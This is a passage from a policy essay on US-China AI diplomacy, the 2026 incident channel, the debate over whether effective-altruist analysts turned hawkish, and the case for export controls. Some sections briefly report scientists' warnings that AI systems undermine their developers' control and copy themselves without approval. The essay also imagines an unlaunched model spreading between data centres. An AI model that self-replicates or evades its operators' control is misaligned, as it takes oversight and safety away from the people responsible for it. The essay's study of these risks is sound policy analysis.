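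Agreements in such talks can also be too general to commit anyone to anything. In October 2025, delegations to a dialogue on the digital economy concluded that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to the consensus text published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). They also discussed tariffs, rare earths and the American export blacklist. An official might learn from the text which subjects a Chinese counterpart is willing to discuss, but not what to do about an AI accident.

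### A shared statement

Scientists can be more specific than governments because they don't have to carry out what they sign. Leading computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, have tried to use this freedom in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which they began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they proposed that national AI safety authorities register advanced models, report incidents to one another and prepare emergency plans.

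The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories, who included Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety assurances from developers, including tests by outsiders before a powerful model is deployed. They also wanted countries to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, with a technically competent international body to coordinate the work. For each red line, testers would examine what a system can do and what it tends to do when it has the chance. In the longer run, the signatories wanted research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to rely on catching faults afterwards.

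The China specialists involved choose participants whom officials will listen to and who are free to sign, and they find wording that means the same in both languages. They also need to know which phrases would embarrass a Chinese signatory at home. Beijing can learn something about the views of its own scientific establishment from Yao's signature, because he is the best-known computer scientist in China and has advised its leaders. It would learn nothing about those views from a text that only foreigners and retired professors could sign.

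Participants in IDAIS have agreed on more precise wording than any the two governments have accepted. However, no signatory could bind a government, and few could bind a company. The Venice proposal on incident reports could have led to the official channel agreed two years later, but no official has publicly credited the scientists, and reporting accidents is an obvious idea with precedents in aviation and nuclear power.

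### Building a Chinese counterpart

When Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, they had no obvious Chinese body to deal with. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025), Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest describe how China got one. They call the people responsible policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who promote an idea inside a political system until they get a chance to carry it out. Among them were Yao; Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who advises the government; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had helped lead the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

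These people had standing in Beijing and had spent years meeting foreigners who worried about AI. They could argue that other countries were forming a group of institutes and that China needed a body to speak for it. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025, at the time of the AI Action Summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new government agency. Carnegie researchers found that its main job so far was to represent China in international discussions. It had no known mandate to test Chinese companies' models before release, whereas the British institute was doing such testing for Western developers with their consent.

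This is the clearest case in which years of contact seem to have helped change an institution inside China. Foreigners gained a point of contact, but the people there cannot order companies to do anything. Then, in June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its duties now included assessing the AI of America's adversaries, so Chinese experts who had hoped to compare testing methods with the institute had to wonder how the Americans would use what they shared.

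### The official talks

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and after months of preparation their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange. The American technical experts were mismatched with the Chinese diplomats they met. A specialist can warn a delegation about this kind of mismatch, but only if someone asks early enough to change who attends.

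When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to another round of dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round never took place under Biden. But at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with a later agreement, evidently this one.

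If that is right, a meeting that seemed to have produced nothing had prepared the most important statement on AI that the two governments have yet agreed on. The statement did not change American practice, because the United States had already made human control of nuclear launches its policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. China had not publicly stated such a policy before, and outsiders cannot inspect Chinese command systems to check whether China follows it. The presidents provided for no inspections and set up no follow-up talks.

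Contact resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Geopolitechs. Treasury Secretary Bessent named talks on AI "protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Washington advertised deals from the wider summit, while Beijing advertised a doctrine of "strategic stability". She calls the result a useful ambiguity.

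Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a dialogue on AI in New York in September, during a round of talks that also covered tariffs and investment. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Analysts had expected the Chinese to ask how Washington would oversee future releases of powerful models, including successors to Anthropic's Mythos, and whether it planned new restrictions on Chinese models that anyone can download. The Americans were expected to complain that Chinese developers had used American models without permission, according to *US and China Set for September AI Talks Amid Security Tensions*, a preview in the trade press.

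After the change of venue, the lead negotiators on both sides were economic officials, who could trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs but had less reason to know how a model might escape its operators' control. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on October 8 when the dialogue would first meet and who would attend, its spokeswoman told him to ask "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A specialist preparing an American delegation would take this as a reason to study He Lifeng's staff.

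### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The American text is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh.

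| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" |
| The dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a channel "for SI incidents" | a channel "for AI incidents" |

Both governments accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, but small differences between their accounts could matter to whoever has to run the channel. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term, and in Xinhua's account of the November summit only Trump does. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference may only be one of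 taste. But an American official could take an "SI incident" to mean trouble with the most powerful systems, while a Chinese official working from the Five-Year Plan, which names deepfakes as a risk, might count a wave of fake videos as an "AI incident".

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum might be as useful as the AI channel if an accident involved a weapon.

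### What happened in November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times reported that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

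Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to take the dialogue forward. It is unclear whether the November session took place. Chinese and American reports of the summit describe what the leaders said and do not mention a separate meeting of AI officials. On November 24, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government is known to have published an outcome, so the public evidence shows only that the two sides agreed to hold the session.

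After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments meant it, this would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024. But in the same interview, Bessent said both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would start without a human. An army could satisfy the second version by having a general approve an attack and leaving every later choice of target to software.

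Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention the military. Chinese summaries often leave things out, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. But in 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons, while this time there is no agreed wording and only the United States has described an agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

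### What a working procedure would need

Suppose a cloud company in Guizhou finds a model running on its servers that no customer started, and traces copies of it to a data centre in Virginia. Under the September agreement, someone in China should alert someone in the United States. The company would first have to recognise this as an incident and know which Chinese agency to tell. The agency would need permission to tell a foreign government, and would have to decide how much to reveal about a Chinese model. In Washington, a person who reads Chinese or has a translator would have to receive the message, believe it, and reach the owner of the data centre before the model spread further.

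A specialist can draft each of these points in advance. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out a similar list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to people close to the negotiations. It identified three subjects on which the November talks could make progress. The two sides could define and grade serious risks. They could agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to do so. They could also bring AI into wider exchanges, so that China takes a full part and more countries are heard. The inclusion of penalties is notable because governments seldom accept them for failing to report their own accidents. A Chinese negotiator may have wanted to test the idea in public, although this kind of commentary isn't binding on anyone.

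As of mid-November, there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some of these arrangements may exist privately, and there would be good reasons to keep details such as telephone numbers secret. But companies will detect most incidents, and they can't follow a reporting rule they haven't seen.

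Even a staffed channel may fail when relations are bad. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs. The equipment worked, but Beijing declined because it did not want to be seen to answer. An AI channel between technical staff might avoid that problem, since taking a call would carry less political meaning, but junior staff may lack the authority to say anything useful.

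Specialists disagree about how much to attempt. Triolo would like the two governments to define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biology and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers that unrealistic for the next phase. It recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from the relevant agencies, without negotiating concessions. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the agenda by type of danger: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He would next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but he thinks an idea that is now official US policy stands in the way.

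The Brookings proposal looks the most achievable, because technical contact would survive a failure to agree on rules. It would also give the channel people on each side who know whom to call, which it now lacks. Abiri's subject is more important if the aim is to prevent an accident and not only to limit its effects, but American policy makes it harder to address. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen meetings to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China regards the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance and the talks with Washington as a supplement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*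 (2026).

### The case against talking, and the reply

A sceptic can point out that the two governments announced plans for AI talks at least four times between November 2023 and September 2026, but only two meetings of officials, in Geneva and New York, are publicly confirmed. The talks have produced one published sentence about nuclear weapons, which repeated existing American policy, and an incident channel that nobody is known to have used. No company in either country is known to have delayed or changed a model because of them. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington also tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips, and Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. On this view, talks let leaders look responsible without changing what they do, and the public may put less pressure on them if it believes the problem is being handled.

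The objection is largely correct about the results so far. No official effort has clearly produced a working procedure, let alone changed conduct. The objection is weaker as a forecast, because most of the official record dates from a few months in 2026, after a two-year gap, and procedures between rivals take time to build. The Lima sentence came six months after a meeting that seemed to have failed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that he saw the emphasis on working-level contact in September as an attempt to make stability last beyond the friendship of two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

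The former American officials in Chow's report value talks for what Washington learns about China, even if no agreement follows. When a Chinese engineer describes how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge, an American expert learns how good the tests are, and perhaps what the model can do. Even a refusal to answer can be informative if the same person answered freely the year before.

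The argument is sound, but the benefit it describes is mainly competitive. Better information lowers catastrophic risk only if it leads to better decisions. Washington might learn that a feared Chinese system does not exist and stop rushing to match it, but news of a Chinese advance could just as easily make Americans rush more. The argument also gives each delegation a reason to send people who listen well and know little, which would undermine the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wanted.

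An incident channel is less exposed to that problem because either government can check whether the channel works without learning the other's secrets. One side can send a test message at an unannounced hour and time how long someone with the authority to act takes to reply.

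## Did safety-motivated analysts become more hawkish?

People from the effective altruism movement have worked on both export controls and talks with China. Critics inside and outside the movement say its analysts in Washington have joined the contest with China that many of them once hoped to prevent. Public documents show that several of these analysts argued for pressure on China's chip supply, but it is much harder to find evidence that the same people were once less hawkish.

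### The charge

In May 2023, the socialist magazine Jacobin published Jacob Davis's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and they often worry about AI for that reason. Davis traced the October 2022 chip rule to Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and to Khan and Flynn at CSET. Even if longtermists had not produced the rule directly, he wrote, it had their "enthusiastic approval". Long extracts from the article appear in West's *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), a running page of short posts and replies on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. Davis went further in February 2024 in another Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*. He claimed that the Biden White House had an "open-door policy"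 for effective altruist think tanks, which used it to push a "hawkish anti-China agenda".

Davis was right that people at CSET proposed controls and later held office. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He gave 2019 as the date of the National Security Commission's advice to stay two generations ahead of China in chips, but that advice comes from its final report of March 2021. He also listed Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow, among the leading advocates of restrictions. But Wolf was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration from 2010 to 2017 and joined CSET only in February 2022, so the centre and its funder probably had little influence on his views.

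Davis also thought that Khan had contradicted himself before the Senate in March 2021. Khan had urged the United States to look for ways to collaborate with China and "avoid races to the bottom", but also to tightly control exports to human rights abusers. But a government can do both. The testimony shows that a leading advocate of chip controls was publicly recommending cooperation with China shortly before he joined the National Security Council staff.

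The Jacobin articles are about influence. According to Davis, longtermists had been pushing for controls since at least 2019, and he did not claim that anyone had changed their mind. The idea that safety-motivated analysts became more hawkish comes mainly from within the movement.

### The argument on the EA Forum

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Ben West wrote on the forum that he used to find it a bit silly to worry that talking about AI's power might start an arms race, since defence leaders were obviously not going to listen to "some random internet charity nerds". He now thought they were listening. His example was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had also worked for a fund in the movement,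 urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Nobody in the discussion could show that the essay had influenced the commission. David Mathers searched the commission's report for Aschenbrenner's name and did not find it.

Michael Dickens, another participant, replied that nearly everyone in the movement who worked on AI safety thought arms races were bad, so the commission had ignored the movement. He searched the commission's witnesses for organisations close to the movement and found only CSET, with two testimonies. He skimmed both and thought neither was clearly for or against an arms race.

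Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed with Dickens. He had heard that a substantial part of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been "quite hawkish for many years", and that several of its leaders basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He said this was mostly rumour and put his confidence at "50/50". He asked three people to clarify their positions: Matheny, by then head of RAND; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy; and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy there. None of them answered in the thread.

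Habryka's estimate of an even chance relies on what others have told him, so it justifies little more than looking for better evidence. He was more confident, at about 80 per cent, that the head of Anthropic had long been hawkish, but that concerns a company rather than the policy analysts. He also said that many people worried about extinction had expressed very hawkish opinions at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas. That is closer to direct evidence, although people at a security conference are unlikely to be typical of the movement.

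A commenter called Dicentra, by contrast, recalled that CSET had a reputation for strongly opposing escalation. By this account, its early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed, and effective altruists helped with that work partly because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Dicentra conceded that some of the same people also supported export controls, whose effect on the danger was less clear.

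Habryka answered that export controls were a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read about them was aimed at beating China. Dicentra replied that some supporters liked the controls because they set China back without directly speeding up American AI. Such support is still hawkish in the sense used here, because the controls put pressure on China. But the commission's proposed crash programme would have sped up American AI, so someone whose main fear was that AI would be developed too fast could support the controls and oppose the programme.

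Another commenter, AGB, questioned the assumption that the movement as a whole had been dovish. He remembered that two to four years earlier its members had been "much bigger" on the need to beat China, and thought this had been the mainstream view just before ChatGPT came out. He cited an August 2022 post by Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the movement. Alexander had asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and said an agreement with China sounded really hard. West did not remember it that way, but admitted that Alexander's post was evidence against his recollection.

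If AGB is right, the analysts could have come to look more hawkish without changing their views. After ChatGPT, the rest of the movement would have grown more worried about racing, while people in Washington kept a position that was ordinary when they took their jobs. One blog post and some conflicting memories are not enough to establish this, but any test of whether the analysts became more hawkish has to allow for it.

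Dickens and Habryka also found a disagreement unrelated to careers. Dickens argued that promoting an arms race is wrong even if there is only a 5 per cent chance that AI will be hard to control. Habryka replied that many effective altruists in AI policy would consider a powerful AI loyal to the Chinese government about as bad as one that nobody controls, although he did not think so.

Suppose that racing would raise the chance of losing control of AI by five percentage points and lower the chance that Beijing controls a dominant AI system by ten. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should favour racing. Dickens thought that China's values presumably include people being alive and having mostly good lives. If that makes the Chinese outcome only a tenth as bad as losing control, the ten-point reduction is worth only one point of loss-of-control risk, and racing is a mistake.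 An analyst could therefore be hawkish and still fear catastrophe as much as before.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Several processes could produce a group of hawkish analysts, and they should leave different traces in what those analysts published.

| Explanation | What the public record should show |
|---|---|
| They held these views from the start | Their first writings on China already favour holding it back, and later ones change little |
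| Employers chose the more hawkish candidates | Individuals change little, but those with tougher early writings get the influential jobs |
| Dovish positions cost influence | People become tougher after they start work in Washington and relax once they no longer need access |
| Evidence changed their minds | Changes follow particular events, the analysts cite those events, and some changes go in the dovish direction |
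| Only the language changed | Recommendations stay the same while the stated reasons vary with the audience |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and some are hard to tell apart. For example, a hawkish employer would pick analysts who were hawkish from the start. Separating those two explanations would require knowing who was rejected for the same jobs, and no such list is public.

Habryka favoured the explanation about influence, though he was not sure of it. His impression was that people mostly adopted these views after spending time in Washington, where "being pro-China is just very costly". He thought it was especially awkward to tell officials that AI would be immensely powerful and then say there was no hurry to get it before China did. His account fits poorly with the rumour that the leaders had been hawkish for many years, unless they had already been in Washington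 for most of that time.

The warning from 80,000 Hours about pressure at national-security think tanks fits Habryka's explanation. The organisation also advises people to resist "influence by osmosis" from colleagues, a subtler process in which they absorb the views around them without trading anything for access. Someone who had hidden dovish views for the sake of a career might express them again after leaving, but someone who had absorbed their colleagues' views would have no reason to. The warnings show that career advisers took the danger seriously, but they are not evidence that it happened to anyone.

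### What CSET told Washington about Chinese AI

Dicentra's claim about CSET is easier to check than the rumours, because the centre published its work. In 2019 Helen Toner, then its director of strategy, testified before the commission that later proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. According to CSET's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, she explained why AI is not a typical dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, how the field benefits from openness, and how restrictions could harm the United States if they were not highly targeted. She also argued against closely linking discussions of AI with those of human rights abuses in Xinjiang, although that link was a popular argument for restrictions.

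80,000 Hours cites an early CSET brief for the estimate that the Chinese government spends about as much on AI research as the American government does, to within an order of magnitude. This estimate would have reassured anyone who believed that Beijing was outspending Washington many times over.

CSET also worked early on immigration. Helen Toner told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that when the centre opened, people in Washington commonly assumed skilled immigrants were good for the economy but only a risk to national security, because they might leak or steal information. CSET's researchers pointed out how much American technology depends on immigrants, who Toner recalled make up about half the founders of top start-ups. The researchers argued against shutting out foreign scientists, including Chinese ones, on the competitive grounds that the United States can recruit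 talent from the whole world, an advantage China mostly lacks.

So Dicentra's memory of CSET's early work is accurate. But research that reduces fears of China doesn't necessarily support dovish policies. An official who learns that China is behind may decide that there is time to talk, or to press the advantage while it lasts. Khan and Flynn's case for equipment controls, for example, depended on a Chinese weakness, its reliance on foreign machines. CSET could therefore publish reassuring findings about Chinese AI and proposals to hold it back within a few months of each other without contradicting itself.

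Toner's position seems to have changed little in six years. In 2025, when she was CSET's interim executive director, she told Wiblin it was not clear that the US and China were racing towards AGI. In a race, she said, whoever crosses the line first wins. That would describe AI only if the first system able to improve itself gave its owner a lasting advantage, and she thought it risky for policymakers to assume it would. She saw little sign that China's leaders expected AGI soon, and she put Chinese companies about nine months behind OpenAI, perhaps more, though that estimate is now more than a year old.

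She also criticised the export controls that her centre had helped to bring about. She said people had agreed on very little about what the controls were for. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a measure that hurt China could win support before anyone had worked out its purpose or how to tell whether it was working. Because she has worked there throughout, her account is good evidence of the pressure that Habryka described. But her career is some evidence against the strongest version of his explanation, since she kept disputing inflated fears of China and still rose to lead the centre.

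Toner did not sound optimistic about talks either. She reported that many American diplomats doubted their value. One reason was a 2015 agreement in which Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets for its companies. According to the consensus she described, the theft stopped but resumed within months. The two governments have since agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, so her remark that they were "barely talking at all" is out of date. Her doubts are weak evidence of hawkishness, because a person can doubt that a negotiation will work without wanting it to fail.

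### Earlier and later statements by other analysts

Khan's position changed most clearly. In 2020 he opposed a general ban on selling advanced chips to China, but he later worked for the administration that imposed one, and he defended the ban after leaving government. He therefore came to favour more pressure on China, but there is no sign that he came to think worse of the Chinese government, which he had already treated as a danger in 2020.

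The timing suggests that new evidence from scaling laws and GPT-3 played a part. This evidence was about AI, so an analyst who learned that compute mattered more than he had thought could recommend tougher controls without changing his opinion of China.

Khan did not return to his earlier view after leaving office. This is only weak evidence that his tougher line was more than a way to keep his influence, because former officials may hope to serve again, and those who helped build the policy under attack have a reputation to protect.

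Buchanan's public position moved less. He treated chips as a tool of national power both in his 2020 article on compute and later, when he wished for tougher, faster controls. The main difference is that in the article he wrote about leverage, which can include offering to sell chips, while his later remarks were about how much to withhold.

Matheny is the hardest of the group to classify. Davis quoted him as saying that it was hard to think of a topic more important than human survival, and also quoted his September 2020 testimony to a House committee in favour of multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. The contrast between the two remarks may not show that he became more hawkish, because CSET had written to the Commerce Department about the democracies' lead as early as January 2019, and Matheny had come to the centre from the intelligence world. If working in Washington changed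 his views, it may have done so before he published anything on Chinese chips.

His position as president of RAND does not show what he thinks now either. RAND does not require its staff to be hawks, and its president need not agree with any of them. Sihao Huang, for example, was working there in 2024 when he called for both an American lead and coordination with China.

Comparing one early text with one late one can be misleading, as the work of another CSET author, Andrew Imbrie, shows. In December 2019 he and Elsa Kania published *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, which 80,000 Hours recommends to readers looking for research questions on coordination with China. Two months later, *Agile Alliances*, with Imbrie as lead author, proposed exploiting chokepoints in chipmaking hardware. He probably thought both kinds of work were useful, but someone who read only these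 two papers might conclude that he had become more hawkish.

The work of Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded, became more cooperative as American policy became tougher on China. In 2023 it surveyed Chinese safety research for foreigners, and in 2025 it wrote a risk framework with a Chinese laboratory. Tse's views may never have changed, but it is equally possible that he adapted to his surroundings, because an organisation in Beijing gains nothing by recommending pressure on China.

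These records give some support to every explanation in the table. The competitive arguments appeared early, in CSET's first letter to the Commerce Department and in the 2020 papers. The reasons given varied with the audience, but CSET's funder and its university already described the centre differently when it was founded, so the variation shows that different descriptions were in use at the same time, not that they changed over time.

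It is also plausible that analysts who were already hawkish were more likely to join the government. Khan, Buchanan, Matheny and Chhabra had all published or testified about controlling chips or the machines that make them, and all four joined the Biden administration in 2021. Toner, who had warned about the harm broad restrictions could do, stayed at CSET. But the administration may have wanted people who understood chips, whatever they thought of China, and nobody outside knows who sought or turned down which post. No safety-motivated analyst in the public record argued for cooperation alone, moved to Washington and then argued only for pressure. Such people may exist, especially among junior staff, who seldom publish under their own names.

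Half a dozen prominent people are a poor sample. They are well known partly because their proposals succeeded, and analysts who left policy work because they disliked its direction are unlikely to be among them.

### The wider China field turned first

American China specialists in general also became more hawkish, and most of them had no connection with effective altruism. They are a useful comparison group because a shift across the field needs no special explanation for the few analysts who feared AI.

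For decades American governments followed a policy of engagement, cooperating with China in the hope of drawing it into a US-led international order. After 2017 "strategic competition" replaced it. The sociologist David McCourt has studied this change in the most detail. In *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making* (McCourt, 2022), he drew on 134 interviews with US-based China experts, held between late 2016 and early 2022. He concluded that the change came less from a reasoned response to China's behaviour than from one set of people replacing another.

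McCourt gives the example of Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, who described China as a great-power competitor in a speech in May 2016. President Obama's White House told the Pentagon to stop using the phrase because it feared that predicting competition would help to cause it. The Trump administration then gave officials who shared Carter's view a free hand and brought in outsiders who had criticised engagement for years. An interviewee from a think tank that had long warned about the Chinese military told McCourt that he and his colleagues had not changed their views, and that the rest of the community had come to agree with them.

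McCourt also found that supporters and opponents of engagement disagreed about what counts as expertise. Supporters prided themselves on their Chinese language skills, their years in the country and their "nuanced" judgement. Opponents saw close ties to China as a source of bias. Officials valued nuance less once they had decided that China was a threat. Personal feelings made the division worse, because supporters were defending their life's work, while critics they had once mocked felt vindicated.

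The signatures on one expert group's reports show how the middle ground shrank. In February 2017, the group published advice for the new administration that called for more firmness but still defended engagement. Twelve participants signed the report and six declined, although most of them broadly agreed about China. By the time a second report appeared in 2019, some of the original members had stopped taking part. One of them told McCourt that at some point "you're too far away from the group" to sign.

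McCourt found it impossible to separate belief from ambition. In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on engagement with China under Obama, published a well-known article that judged the policy a failure. A former State Department official told McCourt that they were positioning themselves for posts in a future Democratic administration, and both later got such posts. McCourt thought that they believed what they wrote and that it was also useful to them. He could not separate the two motives after 134 interviews in a much larger field, so a few published papers will not be enough to separate them for AI analysts.

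Some dispute that new people mattered more than new facts. The China scholar David Shambaugh argues that the case for engagement collapsed because Xi's China became more repressive at home and more assertive abroad. *Breaking the Engagement* (2025), the LSE USAPP blog's review of his book, says he does not regard Trump's election as decisive, since the worries began under Obama and Trump was at first accommodating. In *Knowing the PRC*, McCourt names Shambaugh among the established experts who revised their opinion of engagement, so his book partly explains his own change of mind. McCourt also writes that people in this field seldom change their minds, but concedes that many China experts did.

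McCourt's account has its own weak points. He found his interviewees by starting with well-known experts in Washington and asking them for further names, which helps map a community but is a poor way to count how many of its members changed their minds. His book, which draws on 120 interviews according to the University of Oxford's *The End of Engagement*, also compares China experts with Russia experts. A review that shares the book's title, *The End of Engagement*, reports his argument that Russia experts were cohesive and American policy stayed much the same, while China experts were divided and policy shifted. The comparison suggests that divisions among experts may affect policy, but Russia and China differ in so many other ways that two cases cannot establish this.

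On either account, Washington's turn against engagement came before most of the safety-motivated analysts arrived. CSET opened in 2019, about two years after the turn began, so its staff did not create the hostility to China that they found there. A young analyst who favoured some pressure on China in 2020 was close to the middle of the debate. McCourt (2023) wrote in May of that year that people who still argued for engagement were at most "politely tolerated" and held no positions of authority. That makes it more likely that employers passed over dovish candidates, and that those who were hired learned to be careful. Any newcomer would have faced the same pressures, whether or not they were motivated by AI safety.

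CSET also differed from the organizations around it. In 2019 Toner testified before a commission that McCourt describes as one of the institutions that had given critics of engagement their standing. She warned against broad restrictions, which was not the easiest way to please that audience. But the chip controls went beyond what most hawks had asked for, because few of them had thought about compute. Safety-motivated analysts may have been less hostile to China than many of their colleagues and still have given the government a more powerful tool to use against it.

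### What funders and institutions have said

Open Philanthropy and RAND are not known to have answered the charge in detail. The closest CSET has come to a reply is Toner's interview, in which she accepted that the centre's analysis had influenced the chip controls and said that the strategy behind them had since become muddled. She was not responding to Jacobin or Habryka, and she did not say whether her former colleagues' views had changed.

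80,000 Hours has written more about harm, but mostly about harm that cooperative work might do. In its review, it asks readers to consider what dangerous uses of AI might follow if they helped the two countries reach a compromise. It also warns that working at a Chinese AI company might speed up the technology and make racing worse. The review has no comparable passage about an adviser in Washington whose work makes Beijing less willing to cooperate, which is the harm that Davis and Habryka had in mind. This may be partly because 80,000 Hours has not looked into such government jobs.

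Answering Habryka's request for clarification would still be a sensible place to start. The man who repeated the rumour only half believed it, and readers could check it if Matheny, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser each published what they thought about competition with China in 2018, in 2022 and today, along with documents from the time.

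## Do the controls buy time, and is the time spent on safety?

People who fear an AI catastrophe and support export controls usually rely on a four-step argument. Controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use. With less compute, those developers fall further behind American ones. American developers can then slow down when their systems become dangerous, without China overtaking them. Slowing down lowers the risk, because researchers have more time to find and fix what is wrong with a system. The argument needs all four steps. If the leading companies never slow down, even a perfect chip ban does not change the risk of an accident.

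### Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's versions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its advantage to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept this offer than to compete.

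This is mostly a plan for the balance of power, but Amodei linked it to safety in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay on research into how AI models work internally. He wrote that if democracies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they may be able to "spend" part of it on that research before going further. He believed well-enforced export controls could provide a lead of one or two years, which could determine whether developers can reliably inspect a model's inner workings by the time they most need to.

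Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes a similar argument on a shorter timetable. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into about one. During that year, a country two years ahead could hold back for some months to make sure its systems did what their developers intended, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. Aschenbrenner relied less on chip controls than Amodei did and more on stopping Chinese spies from stealing American models and research ideas. He also expected the US government to take charge of AI development, which would let it slow every American developer at once.

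Both men have a commercial interest in the subject. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, and Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund built around AI. A more serious difficulty is that under each plan the democracies would hurry first and be careful later. Someone would have to recognise when the dangerous stage had begun and have the authority to stop, after years in which everyone involved had been rewarded for speed.

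### How much compute China is missing

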